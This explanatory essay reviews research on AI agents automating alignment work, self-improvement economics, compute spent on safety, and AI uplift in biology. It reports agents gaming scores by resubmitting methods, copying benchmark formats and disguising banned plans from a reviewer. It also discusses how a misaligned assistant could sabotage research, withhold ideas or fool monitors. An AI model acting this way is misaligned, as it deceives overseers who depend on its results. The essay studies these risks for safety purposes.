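For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's results.

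For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scored √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it made no progress on one of them, it scored zero. This pushed the agents towards methods that changed the model's behaviour generally. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

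When the agents used several benchmarks, their methods generalised. On all ten problems, their top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The agents had to avoid significant losses on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so they couldn't succeed by making the model useless.

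Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

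The agents' lead is much less impressive than it sounds, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

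The price difference is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to help align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. With only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But the early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, and the score covers only the ten problems in the study, so the result doesn't show how close the model was to being safe overall.

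### Problems without a benchmark

The agents made progress because they had a score to improve, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to work towards. But engineers judging a new AI worry most about failures that nobody has thought to measure, or that the AI hides during tests.

Slow feedback also makes alignment research harder. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked on a job for three days, observing it once would take longer than the agents' entire run. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If they are right, the same assistant would tend to help capability more than alignment, even if a company split the assistant's time equally between the two.

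Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He hopes that a huge amount of this research could help people automate the harder kinds safely. For example, automated researchers might make monitors good enough for people to trust an AI with work they can't check themselves. But it is also hard to check whether those monitors work against an AI that is trying to fool them.

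*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that the plan could fail even if the AI is honest. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so an automated programme could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. The research would look convincing, and developers would launch the next AI wrongly believing they had made it safe.

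If AI assistants give engineers a persuasive but mistaken argument that a new AI is safe, the engineers may approve a design they would otherwise have rejected. This is worse than finding no solution, since engineers who know they have failed can refuse to launch. Capability research has this problem less often, because a model that can't do the job usually disappoints its users soon after release.

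A misaligned assistant could make matters worse by sabotaging the research. It could report false results, though repeating the experiment might expose them. It could also withhold good ideas, which would be harder to catch. If an assistant thinks of a way to detect its own deception and never mentions it, the engineers have nothing to check and may conclude that the problem is very difficult.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Resubmitting was the only kind of cheating that worked, and the paper reports no methods produced by cheating.

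That is fairly reassuring about agents that weren't trying hard to avoid detection. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the arrangement lacked the diversity that Drexler wanted among critics. An agent with a flaw that the model couldn't recognise in itself might have passed every check. The search also looked for agents that broke rules to raise their scores, so it could have missed one that quietly held back its best idea.

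### How much does AI speed up its own development?

AI now does a larger share of AI development. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

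The rise is large, but Anthropic designed the index and produced the ratings from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. An agent could lead a quarter of the tasks while the time needed for large training runs still limits the pace of research.

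Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the capability loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or more chips. In their model, better AI raises research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The loop sustains an acceleration if

r × x × k > 1

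Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. It is about 1, because algorithmic progress and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The number k is how strongly better algorithms raise capability, which the paper puts at about 6.5. The unknown is x, the extra research effort a company gets from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The loop therefore sustains an acceleration if x is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

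Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is a 9% increase per point, compounded. At 15% per point, Claude would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

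So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet. The true figure is probably below 9%, since Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Even if the loop doesn't sustain itself, capability can grow very quickly while companies keep adding chips and staff.

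Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They warn that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place. The acceleration might come first in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics. That would help with the ten measurable problems that Chen and colleagues studied, but help less with the vaguer research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

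Capability progress may also slow down. Experiments need computing power, and some improved algorithms only help in larger training runs. AI may also quickly use up the easy improvements in one part of the training process, so that further gains depend on progress in another. These limits would give safety researchers more time, as long as their work doesn't need the same scarce chips.

### Who gets the AI labour?

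In a rare published measurement, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. Mint reports that the share was about 12% for research driven by AI.

| Computing power at Anthropic, one week in July | Safety | Everything else | Everything else for each unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research and development | 6% | 94% | 16 |
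| Research driven by AI | 12% | 88% | 7 |

Safety therefore makes up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-driven work than of its research overall. This is modest evidence of the differential use that Carlsmith wants, but safety still accounts for only one unit in eight.

The share of computing power doesn't determine which side gains more. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time but less computing power than training a leading model. The experiments by Chen and colleagues, for example, needed little computing power. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers the percentages conservative. But the figures cover a single week at one company, and it isn't obvious what they include. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same percentages as "safety monitoring", which would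 be narrower than safety research. Monitoring today's agents is useful, but it won't necessarily help anyone control a more capable AGI.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether other companies do better. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A more useful measurement would compare what AI labour achieves for safety and for capability, such as how many months it cuts from fixing a known safety problem and from training a better model, but nobody has published one.

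### Dangerous tools in human hands

An AI tool can also increase danger while doing what its operator wants. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 page written mainly by Grace, lists several ways this could happen. AI might speed up the invention of things like engineered plagues, or give a small group enormous destructive power without giving anyone else a defence. More powerful technologies could also cause worse accidents.

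The most distinctive argument on the page is that AI could make unpopular projects easier to carry out. Until now, anyone who wanted to do something enormous needed the labour of many people. That has held back mass murderers, because most people would refuse to help and many would try to stop them. If AI can do most of the work, a terrible project needs only a few willing participants. This protection never depended on anyone being more intelligent than the murderer, so an obedient tool could remove it without becoming an agent with its own goals.

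AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that AI should speed up work on preventing these disasters too. Neither argument includes an estimate of the size of the effects.

Biology has some of the best evidence on how much AI helps people without training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

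On the main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the individual steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and the trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI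 might help or might make no difference.

AI helped novices much more when they worked on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work evidently takes practised manual skill as well as knowledge, at least until laboratories automate more of the manual work.

The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained people working on defences. The paper suggests that experts may benefit more than novices because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. If so, the same model might help a vaccine laboratory more than it helps an untrained attacker, but it would also help an attacker who had worked in such a laboratory. Finding out whether biological AI tools help defence more than attack would require a similar trial with trained defenders, repeated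 as the models improve.
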